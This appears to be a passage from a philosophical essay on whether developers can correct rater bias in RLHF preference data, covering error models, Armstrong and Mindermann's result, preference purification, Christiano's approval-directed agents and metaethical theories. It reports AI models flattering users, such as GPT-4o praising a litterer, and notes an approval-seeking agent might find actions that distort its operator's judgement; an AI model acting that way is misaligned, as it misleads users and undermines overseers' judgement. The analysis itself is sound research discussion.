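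Machine learning normally aims at accurate prediction, and a perfect prediction of someone's behaviour includes their mistakes. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of their errors to determine which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". Bradley-Terry's error model covers only random variation, so any bias that persists across comparisons becomes part of the score.

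Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is about right. Checking school mathematics is arguably such a task, unlike advising someone about a quarrel.

### Opposite values, same choices

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a similar worry is justified. They divide behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which includes all the person's biases and turns those wants into choices, which are all an observer sees.

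Suppose a rater judges three pairs of answers. The rater picks a confident correct answer over a hedged wrong one, a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one, and a hedged correct answer over a hedged wrong one. At least four explanations fit:

| What the rater values | How the rater chooses | Best answers by those values |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Trusts the more confident answer, and checks the facts only if the tone is equal | Confident correct, hedged correct, hedged correct |
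| Confidence (+2) and accuracy (+1) | Picks the answer with the higher total | The three answers the rater chose |
| Confidence (−2) and accuracy (−1) | Picks the answer with the lower total | Hedged wrong, hedged correct, hedged wrong |
| Nothing | Follows a habit | None |

A rater who always picks the answer they value less makes the same choices as a rater with the opposite values who always picks the answer they value more. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner (a mapping from reward functions to behaviour). This is because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

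Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the values and the planner adds only a few instructions to the program, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Explanations in which people want exactly what they choose, or want nothing, are among the simplest.

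A realistic explanation is probably longer, since it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and call it a conjecture. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

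Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when others are being irrational, and infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which observation alone does not supply. Such assumptions easily rule out the idea that raters are trying to pick the worse answer, which nobody seriously believes. They are less useful for telling whether a rater who chose a confident answer values accuracy but was misled by the tone, or likes a confident tone. Whether to correct the choice depends on which is true.

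### What more data and better raters would change

Each standard therefore involves an assumption. The table also covers what would happen if developers paid for more careful or more expert raters.

| Standard | Extra assumption | Likely effect of better raters |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on controlled pairs | These matter more than choices between ordinary answers | Different verdicts, and so a different standard |
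| Equal length, or no correlation with length | Length deserves no credit of its own | Perhaps a smaller lean, since they could check the content |
| Answer key | Truth and honest probabilities matter more than an appealing tone | Fewer missed errors |
| Facts about the user's belief | Truth matters more than support | Fewer shared misconceptions, but perhaps the same wish to be kind |
| Community verdict | People with no stake judge better | Little, if they still hear only one side |
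| Model Spec or later interest | The company or the user's later self has the better view | None |
| Assumed true reward | The chosen measure captures what matters | None |

Collecting more comparisons from the same raters gives a more precise estimate of how much they favor a feature, but it doesn't show whether favoring it is an error. Lamparth and colleagues say that separating the useful part of a feature from the spurious part requires stronger assumptions or other evidence, such as interventions or trusted labels.

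*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a reason why a bias might persist even if raters work independently. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing answer over a plain one 50% of the time, and raters under strain do so 70% of the time. If 40% of the labels come from raters under strain, the soothing answer wins 58% of comparisons. Increasing the number of independent labels from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the margin of error from about 3 points to 0.3, but the estimate still centers on 58%. The paper presents such shifts as a hypothesis to test and does not measure them.

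Better working conditions could bring the figure down from 58% to 50%, but more labels could not. Calling the 50% correct and the 58% biased assumes that rested raters are better judges of the answer. That is plausible for a factual question but less obvious for advice to someone who is exhausted, because a rater under strain may understand better what that person needs.

Paying for raters with more time or expertise could help more with confidently stated errors, since such raters would presumably catch some that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed. A developer would still need some trusted answers to check whether the new judgements were better.

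A milder assumption might reduce the need for an answer key. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests treating people as *resource-rational*, meaning that they make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, choices made after longer thought are better evidence of what someone values. A developer could give raters a few minutes with each pair, then an hour and access to reference works. If the raters stopped choosing confident wrong answers, the developer could reasonably infer that they had valued accuracy all along and used tone as a shortcut for judging it. If they kept choosing those answers even after finding the errors, they probably like the tone.

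Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas but thought they would be extremely difficult to apply in general. Applying them to raters is easier, because a developer knows how much time the raters had and can change it. The inference still requires an assumption, because raters who like a confident tone might hide that preference when paid to check facts.

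### Whether there is a preference underneath

Economists face a similar problem when people's choices are inconsistent. Some try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without mistakes, an approach the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls *preference purification*. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that there may be no underlying preference to reconstruct.

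In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had received a mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it does not tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Similarly, longer answers tended to lose in controlled pairs and win in ordinary comparisons, which does not tell us which of the raters' choices about length to correct.

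A defender of purification might ask what the person would choose with full information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They compare him with a "SuperReasoner", who has all three advantages but otherwise shares Joe's feelings. SuperReasoner knows how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but he may still find neither better overall and feel drawn to whichever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can see no principle of reasoning that he would break by taking it. His choices could then depend on the display as much as Joe's do, even though he makes no mistakes.

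This objection applies most directly to the leaderboard correction for length. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for doctors who must choose on behalf of an unconscious patient. The doctor would fit an equation to the patient's earlier answers, including terms for known biases, then set those terms to their unbiased values and use the result to choose. Length-controlled AlpacaEval does the same with its length term. The equation always gives a result, even if the judge has no settled preference between two answers of equal length.

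Infante and colleagues grant that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy suppliers sell exactly the same product at different prices, a customer who wants to pay less but picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, which anyone can check by comparing prices. Corrections based on facts are even easier to defend. The claim that muscle turns into fat is false whatever anyone prefers, so a developer can correct an answer that affirms it without assuming a hidden preference. The developer must also decide that truth should outweigh support, but that decision isn't a claim about what raters secretly want.

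A defender could also give up the inner agent and define a purified preference as the one that would fit best with a person's other attitudes. Suppose a rater says that padding is a fault, complains about long answers and regrets choosing them, but keeps doing so when in a hurry. It is reasonable to treat those choices as mistakes by the rater's own lights. This defence works only where the rater's other attitudes point the same way. (In a further exchange, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.)

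Infante and colleagues attribute a more cautious proposal to the economists Bernheim and Rangel, which is to rely only on preferences that stay the same when irrelevant conditions change. A developer could then reward structure, which was preferred in both controlled and ordinary comparisons, and neither reward nor penalize length. But a reward model must score every answer, and treating length as neutral is also a decision about how much length is worth.

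### Judging an assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They argue that reward modelling already works somewhat like this. Developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and seldom ask what the raters would enjoy. The raters' choices are then evidence about how well an answer meets these criteria.

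When raters are given a specific criterion, their choices can clearly be mistaken. A rater who is asked which answer is more truthful, and picks the friendlier one instead, has answered the wrong question. The developer can correct that choice without a theory of what the rater secretly prefers. When raters are asked only for the "better" answer, it is much harder to call a preference for warmth or detail an error.

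For general-purpose assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant is uncertain about what people want, leaves hard choices to them, respects their deeper values, and takes other people's interests into account. The last requirement supports correcting GPT-4o's praise for someone who left rubbish in a park, because the rubbish affects other visitors. The ideal gives little help in deciding how long or how warm an answer should be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they have no definitive list of criteria and leave the details to a collective decision.

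They also doubt that a simple majority should settle such standards. If most raters miss a demeaning remark, a model trained on their verdicts can learn to make such remarks. One alternative is to give more weight to the people the remark would affect, who may also understand the harm better. For a quarrel, this might mean asking people who have been on both sides of similar disputes instead of whoever happens to read the forum.

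### The case for taking preference data as they are

Some would say that developers should not correct raters at all. Every correction moves authority from many raters to a few developers, who have their own biases and sometimes a commercial interest. If developers cannot show from the data that raters are mistaken, they may simply be imposing a different taste by overruling them. Past corrections also give some reason for restraint, since newer reward models penalised correct answers for being verbose, and accuracy fell after a heavy length penalty was applied.

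Economists have a long tradition of such restraint. Thoma (2020) asks how welfare economics can keep its anti-paternalist ideal when people choose inconsistently, and finds Sugden's critique of purification powerful. According to Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Sugden wants to base economics on contractarianism instead of utilitarianism. Contractarianism is the view that rules get their authority from what people could agree to. A developer who accepted something similar might offer users a choice of models instead of deciding which preferences are mistaken.

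This position still allows any correction that brings the reward model closer to its raters, such as those for the planted phrase and for jargon. A developer could stop rewarding a line such as "Confidence: 9", unless raters turned out to like it, and could adjust GPT-4's verdicts on a leaderboard to bring them closer to human votes. The position would not allow a developer to penalize agreement with false beliefs where raters really prefer agreement, or to use Reddit verdicts to overrule users' ratings of personal advice.

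It should also allow developers to limit optimisation, because strong training can exaggerate a preference that the reward model has learned accurately. Developers do not need to call the preference a mistake to prevent this.

But there is no neutral way to take the data "as they are", because someone has already chosen the raters, written their instructions and decided which answers to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a result that pooling many raters' comparisons into one reward model is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how many others it beats. Other rules could produce a different winner from the same votes. *Rater State Bias* points to research that preserves disagreement between raters instead of reducing it to a majority label. A developer who wanted to respect raters' choices would have good reason to preserve their disagreement too.

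The case for restraint is strongest in disputes about taste, such as how warm an answer should be, and weakest when a user relies on a checkable claim. Someone who asks about mixing ibuprofen with blood thinners needs a true answer, and whether the combination is safe doesn't depend on what most raters believe.

### What developers should report

For others to judge a correction, a report should state:

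1. whether the claim is that the reward model departs from its raters, or that the raters are mistaken, and by what standard;
2. who supplied the standard, what question they answered, and how much time, information and pay they had;
3. which assumption the data could not test, such as that length deserves no credit of its own;
4. what would count as overcorrection, decided before seeing the results;
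5. how often the correction overrules the raters' majority, with examples;
6. whether the correction still looks successful by at least one other plausible standard.

Had Bharadwaj and colleagues chosen between their two standards in advance, readers would know whether to count their sycophancy result as a failure.

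## Whether correcting approval commits designers to a theory of value

A developer who trains a model not to flatter, even when its raters prefer flattery, holds that people can approve of a bad answer. The developer need not also believe in facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks. Correcting raters is incompatible with the simple theory that whatever people approve of is good, but several other theories can make sense of it, including some that do not start from such facts.

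### The argument from correction

A designer can use approval in two ways. Someone who treats *approval as evidence* takes it as a fallible sign of something else, such as whether an answer is useful, much as a doctor takes a high temperature as a sign of infection. Someone who treats *approval as the goal* wants the system to win as much of it as possible and asks nothing more of an answer. The argument that correction rules out the goal of raw approval has three steps:

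1. To call a stable pattern of approval an error is to hold that approval can be wrong.
2. If "good" simply means "approved by these raters", their approval can't be wrong.
3. So whoever corrects rater bias is not treating these raters' raw approval as the goal.

The argument doesn't apply to corrections that only bring a reward model closer to its raters' judgments, as with jargon, because these don't imply that the raters' approval was mistaken. It also applies only to stable patterns of approval. A designer who equates good with approved can still dismiss a stray click, because the rater approved of one answer and clicked the other.

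The claim that approval can't be wrong holds for the raters as a group, but "approved" is ambiguous. A rater may approve of accuracy in general and still choose a false answer because it sounds confident. A designer could then call that choice an error by the rater's own standards. But this designer is judging the choice against the rater's general attitude, and so is no longer using raw approval as the standard.

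The conclusion needs the most care because it moves from what "good" means to what the designer is trying to achieve, and the two can differ. A company might believe that flattery is bad for people and still maximise thumbs-up ratings because high ratings sell subscriptions. It might also train against flattery to win approval, if it expects users to tire of being flattered. Its goal would still be approval, but users' future approval, which the preference data don't record.

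Correcting for rater bias means deliberately giving up some of the raters' approval. If 62% of raters would rather hear that muscle turns into fat, a model that denies it will lose 62% of its comparisons with a model that affirms it. A designer who wanted only to win those comparisons would have no reason to make the correction.

### The designer who just likes short answers

A designer might reply that nobody has made an error. On this view, the raters prefer longer answers than the designer does, and "length bias" is just the usual name for this difference. This position is coherent. Short answers also cost less to produce and take less time to read, so a company can have reasons to want them without claiming that anyone is wrong.

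Raw approval still isn't the goal here, because the designer's preference has replaced the raters'. But the word "bias" is now misleading. On Kelly's account, a bias departs from a standard of correctness, and these raters have departed only from the designer's taste. A designer who loved long answers could just as justifiably call the first designer biased towards brevity.

The position is also hard to maintain. Suppose the designer's length penalty ranks the ibuprofen answer without the warning about blood thinners above the one with it. Most designers would say they had set the penalty too high. But if they only wanted short answers, they got what they wanted. To call the penalty a mistake, they have to admit that their own preference can be judged by something else, such as whether readers come to harm. They could insist that they have merely noticed a second, stronger preference for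 safe answers. That is consistent, but it means they can never have weighed the two preferences wrongly, only changed their mind.

### Approval-directed agents

If treating approval as the goal is such a poor idea, it may seem odd that Christiano, who warned that good predictions of human behaviour include human mistakes, has also proposed building AI systems around approval. Most designs for advanced AI have the system pursue a goal, by choosing whatever it expects to lead to the best outcomes on some measure. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano describes an agent that instead picks the action *a* with the highest value of

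V(a) = the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* a good action, upon reflection

This resembles RLHF, but less than it may seem, because "upon reflection" excludes a good deal of what raters do in practice.

In Christiano's example, an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The operator only needs to judge which box is more likely to hold it, using at least the evidence the agent has and thinking for at least as long. He therefore means approval from someone who has considered the choice and is at least as well informed as the agent. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers fell well short of this, since they missed most of the errors in assertive answers. If a model has information that an answer is doubtful and the rater has no way to tell, the rater's choice isn't the kind of approval Christiano's agent is supposed to seek.

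The operator doesn't treat approval as the final standard. Christiano advises operators to rate one action higher than another if they expect it to have better consequences. The agent's goal is therefore approval, which the operator treats as evidence of how good an action's consequences will be. Christiano also accepts that such an agent would play the chess moves its operator thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

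This leaves the theory of value open, and Christiano counts it as an advantage that the design doesn't commit anyone to a particular representation of values. But he calls defining "reflection" a tricky philosophical problem. Training a system on reflective judgements also requires people to do the reflecting, perhaps in week-long sessions with AI assistants, and he leaves open whether that would inform them well enough. Much longer reflection might change what they care about. An agent that seeks high ratings may also find actions whose mere description distorts the operator's judgement. Flattery looks like a mild case of this, since flattering replies in the advice experiments made people more convinced that they were in the right and also received higher ratings.

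### Four views of a mistaken preference

Suppose most raters preferred GPT-4o's praise for the person who hung rubbish on a tree to a franker reply, and a developer says they were wrong to prefer it. The meaning of the developer's claim depends on the theory of value. The table has five rows because simple subjectivism has two versions.

| View | What the developer's remark amounts to | Could all the raters be wrong? |
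|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism about the raters | A contradiction, since the better answer just is the one they preferred | No |
| Simple subjectivism about the speaker | A report that the developer disapproves of the preference | Yes, whenever the developer disapproves |
| Idealised approval | A claim that the preference would not survive ideal conditions | Yes, unless conditions were already ideal |
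| Expressivism | An expression of disapproval of the preference | Yes |
| Realism | A claim that the preference gets the facts about value wrong | Yes |

*Simple subjectivism* holds that a claim about value reports what somebody approves of. If that somebody is the raters, the developer can't correct them. If it is whoever is speaking, the developer can. But then, when the developer says the raters were wrong and a rater says they were right, both are truthfully describing their own attitudes, so they don't disagree about anything. The developer can be mistaken only by misjudging their own feelings. This theory best suits a designer whose only reason for the correction is that they like short answers.

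On theories of *idealised approval*, value depends on what people would approve of in better conditions than they are actually in. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that ethical claims are about the reactions of an ideal observer. An encyclopedia text hosted by the Swiss university EPFL lists the observer's traits: complete knowledge of the nonmoral facts, unlimited powers of perception and imagination, no personal stake, no passions that would sway the judgement, consistency, and otherwise an ordinary human nature. Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, puts ordinary people in the observer's place. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. Smith (1989), who defends a similar theory of right action, treats Firth's view and Lewis's as related. (Terminology varies. *What Would Lewis Do?*, a paper on ethics and decision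 theory, counts the view that the good is what one desires in ideal circumstances as a form of subjectivism.)

These theories give a developer something to investigate. Raters could learn why the park has no bins, and that the model sides with whoever is asking, and then choose again. But the result depends on which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, two questions Lewis raises about his own definition.

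A developer who wrote "unmoved by flattery" into the ideal conditions would get a verdict against flattery by definition and learn nothing from it. Firth avoids a similar circle by requiring knowledge only of nonmoral facts. The Reddit voters partly fit his description because they have no stake in the quarrel, but they have heard only one side of it. If "we" means only the user, a user who still endorses flattery after reflection has made no mistake. If it also includes the other people who use the park, their reactions count too.

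Suppose raters choose again with better information. A realist about value would run this experiment because informed people are more likely to recognise which answer is good. A theory of idealised approval instead defines a good answer as one that informed people would approve of. The raters would make the same choices whichever view is correct, so the experiment would not show that the theory of idealised approval is true.

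*Realism* takes value judgements to describe the world. Gamester (2022) explains in *Fallibility without Facts* that, on this view, a judgement is correct if the world is as the judgement represents it. Every rater and developer could then be permanently wrong about how much warmth an answer should have. Realism gives the claim that raters were mistaken its strongest meaning, though it helps least in checking whether they were. A realist developer cannot measure the facts about warmth directly and would have to rely on careful testers and informed raters, like everyone else.

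Defenders of a related view, the *error theory*, agree that value judgements are meant to describe the world but think there is nothing for them to describe. On this view, the developer's criticism would be as mistaken as the raters' claim that the answer was good. A developer who believed this could still prefer candid models, but would have to defend the preference as a taste or a policy.

### How an expressivist can call raters wrong

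*Expressivists* deny that the basic function of value judgements is to describe anything. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer, an early defender of such a view, distinguished reporting an attitude from expressing it. "I disapprove of flattery" is a report about the speaker, and evidence that the speaker secretly enjoys flattery would count against it. The same evidence would make someone who says "flattery is bad" look like a hypocrite, but it wouldn't show that flattery is fine. On Ayer's view, "flattery is bad" expresses disapproval without claiming that anyone disapproves. A developer and a rater can therefore disagree as two people do when one wants the window open and the other wants it shut.

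That alone doesn't explain why the developer should call the raters mistaken rather than merely different, but later expressivists have more to say. Gamester draws on Allan Gibbard's idea of higher-order norms, which govern the acceptance of other norms. People approve or disapprove of how a judgment is reached as well as of the judgment itself. A developer who objects to choosing an answer because it is longer, or because it praises the rater, can express that objection by saying that the raters went wrong. The raters will often share the objection, since few people would be comfortable learning that they had preferred one account of a drug's risks because it was longer.

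An expressivist can deny that the value of an answer depends on the developer's attitudes. Speaker subjectivism implies that if everyone came to like padding, the developer included, padding would be a merit, since the developer's approval would have changed. An expressivist can reject that claim, because accepting it means approving, now, of padding in an imagined world where everybody likes it. The developer can picture that world, treat the liking as just one fact about it, and still disapprove of the padded answers because they waste the reader's time.

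Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, notes that Simon Blackburn and others have repeatedly made this reply to the charge that expressivism is a disguised form of subjectivism. An expressivist can therefore say that flattering someone who asks for an honest opinion would be bad even if every rater always loved such answers.

Blackburn calls his programme *quasi-realism*. As Ridge describes it, a realist starts with moral facts and explains moral judgement as an attempt to represent them. A quasi-realist starts with the psychology of moral judgement and tries to earn the right to say what realists say. The right to talk of truth is fairly easy to earn. If "it is true that padding is a fault" means no more than "padding is a fault", then anyone who can say the second can say the first.

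This brings quasi-realism close to realism as some realists understand it. In *There's Nothing Quasi About Quasi-Realism*, Kramer (2017) argues that moral realism is best developed as a moral doctrine, and he distinguishes quasi-realism, understood in this way, from expressivism. If he is right, the claim that flattery would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it is a moral position, and a developer could hold it without first settling what moral judgements are.

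### Could the developer be fundamentally wrong?

Gamester observes that a deflationary notion of truth lets people restate their opinions about value, but doesn't explain how they can think that one of those opinions might be mistaken. Developers need to be able to think this about their own rules, such as a rule against flattery.

Blackburn's explanation starts from the qualities people admire in a judge, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. Other people lack these to some degree and form bad opinions as a result, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to think oneself exempt. When people worry that an opinion of theirs is wrong, they are worrying that it rests on such a defect and that they would give it up if they improved.

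Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, objects that this fails for the deepest errors. He calls a belief stable if it would survive every change its holder would welcome as an improvement. Suppose a developer's opposition to flattery and a user's fondness for it are both stable. The developer can think the user is wrong because the user started from poor standards and improved only by those standards. But if being wrong means being unable to survive improvement, the developer can't think the same about their own stable opinion. Quasi-realism then seems to give each of its followers an immunity from error that nobody else has, which is the smugness Blackburn wanted to avoid. Ridge reports that Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon both regard a version of this objection as especially damaging to expressivism.

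Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused a change that is an improvement with a change that the believer would regard as one. A developer with a poor idea of what counts as improvement might keep an opinion through every change they would welcome, but lose it under a change that really made them wiser. Ridge accepts the point but agrees with Sebastian Köhler that the problem can return, because Blackburn never says exactly what state of mind "I might be fundamentally mistaken" expresses.

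Ridge's own answer distinguishes "would" from "could". Someone can be confident that a pen would fall if they dropped it without being completely certain that it could not stay in the air. Likewise, a developer can be confident that their opposition to flattery would survive any amount of further thought, while allowing that some consideration they cannot now imagine could change their mind. If they insist that no possible consideration could move them, Ridge says, they are indeed smug, but through their own fault rather than the theory's. His answer assumes that expressivists can explain degrees of confidence in moral claims, which he admits is not a trivial assumption.

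Gamester thinks Ridge has answered a slightly different question from Egan's. Egan wanted to know how a developer's opinion could be stable and mistaken at once, whereas Ridge has shown how a developer might be wrong to think that their opinion is stable. In the same way, a pen that would fall could fail to fall, but it couldn't both fall and not fall.

Other replies try to make the asymmetry harmless. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, asks what sort of vice smugness is. He imagines clever creatures in a remote galaxy with a horrible morality, and sees no point in announcing that they are wrong and he is right. Gamester asks what Lenman would say if they came to Earth. A company whose users talk to its model every day cannot rely on such distance. Bex-Priestley (2018) would accept the asymmetry. Gamester agrees when the other person's outlook is worse by one's own standards, for example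 because it is less informed or less coherent, but thinks it would be arbitrary to privilege one's own outlook when the other is no worse.

His solution is to give every reasonable outlook equal standing. Let W be the set of outlooks that the developer could reach through successive improvements, starting from their present one, and let V be the same set for an equally reasonable user. A set *favours* a judgement if, from any outlook in it, improvement can lead to a point after which no further improvement would overturn the judgement. Then:

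- a judgement is determinately correct if W and V both favour it;
- it is determinately incorrect if both favour its opposite;
- otherwise it is neither.

Suppose that, however much the developer and the user both improved, the developer would still think it wrong to tell an exhausted person a comforting half-truth, and the user would still think it kind. Neither view is then determinately correct. The developer no longer claims a special immunity from error, but also can't justifiably say that this user is wrong. The developer might still train the model to be candid by default, because other people live with the consequences of the advice, but couldn't describe that as removing the user's bias.

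This reply seems to me the most useful one for anyone who corrects raters, but it has a weak point. Gamester grants that judging which outlooks are reasonable is itself a value judgment, and that one can get it wrong. Developers who are quick to dismiss users as badly informed will conclude that most of their own opinions are determinately correct.

Even if every reply to Egan fails, an expressivist can still correct raters, because Egan grants that other people can be fundamentally wrong. The difficulty is in admitting that the developer's own standards might be fundamentally wrong. Theories of idealised approval may face a similar difficulty if "we" means people like the developer, since whatever those people would value under ideal conditions would then be valuable. Realism doesn't face this difficulty, which is a point in its favour, but that point comes from reflection on moral error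 in general, and training a reward model adds nothing to it.

### Errors of fact and the price of accuracy

Correcting rater bias therefore rules out the raters' raw approval as the standard, but it is compatible with idealised approval, expressivism and realism. Strictly, the developer could also be a subjectivist about their own tastes, if they stopped saying that the raters made a mistake.

Correcting factual errors requires even less, because nobody needs a theory of value to identify them. The claim that muscle turns into fat is false on all of these views. A model that assigns 95% confidence to an answer with a 60% chance of being right is overconfident, which worsens its Brier score by about 0.12 on average, and even an error theorist about value would calculate the same figure.

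How to correct the overstatement is a separate question. Suppose that the assured tone adds 0.3 to an answer's score because raters like it, and the developer subtracts *w* times a penalty for overstating. The honest answer then scores higher only if *w* is above about 2.4. A developer who sets *w* at 1 has decided that a reassuring tone is worth that much inaccuracy. This is not a mistake about probability, and anyone who thinks it is a bad decision is making a value judgement.
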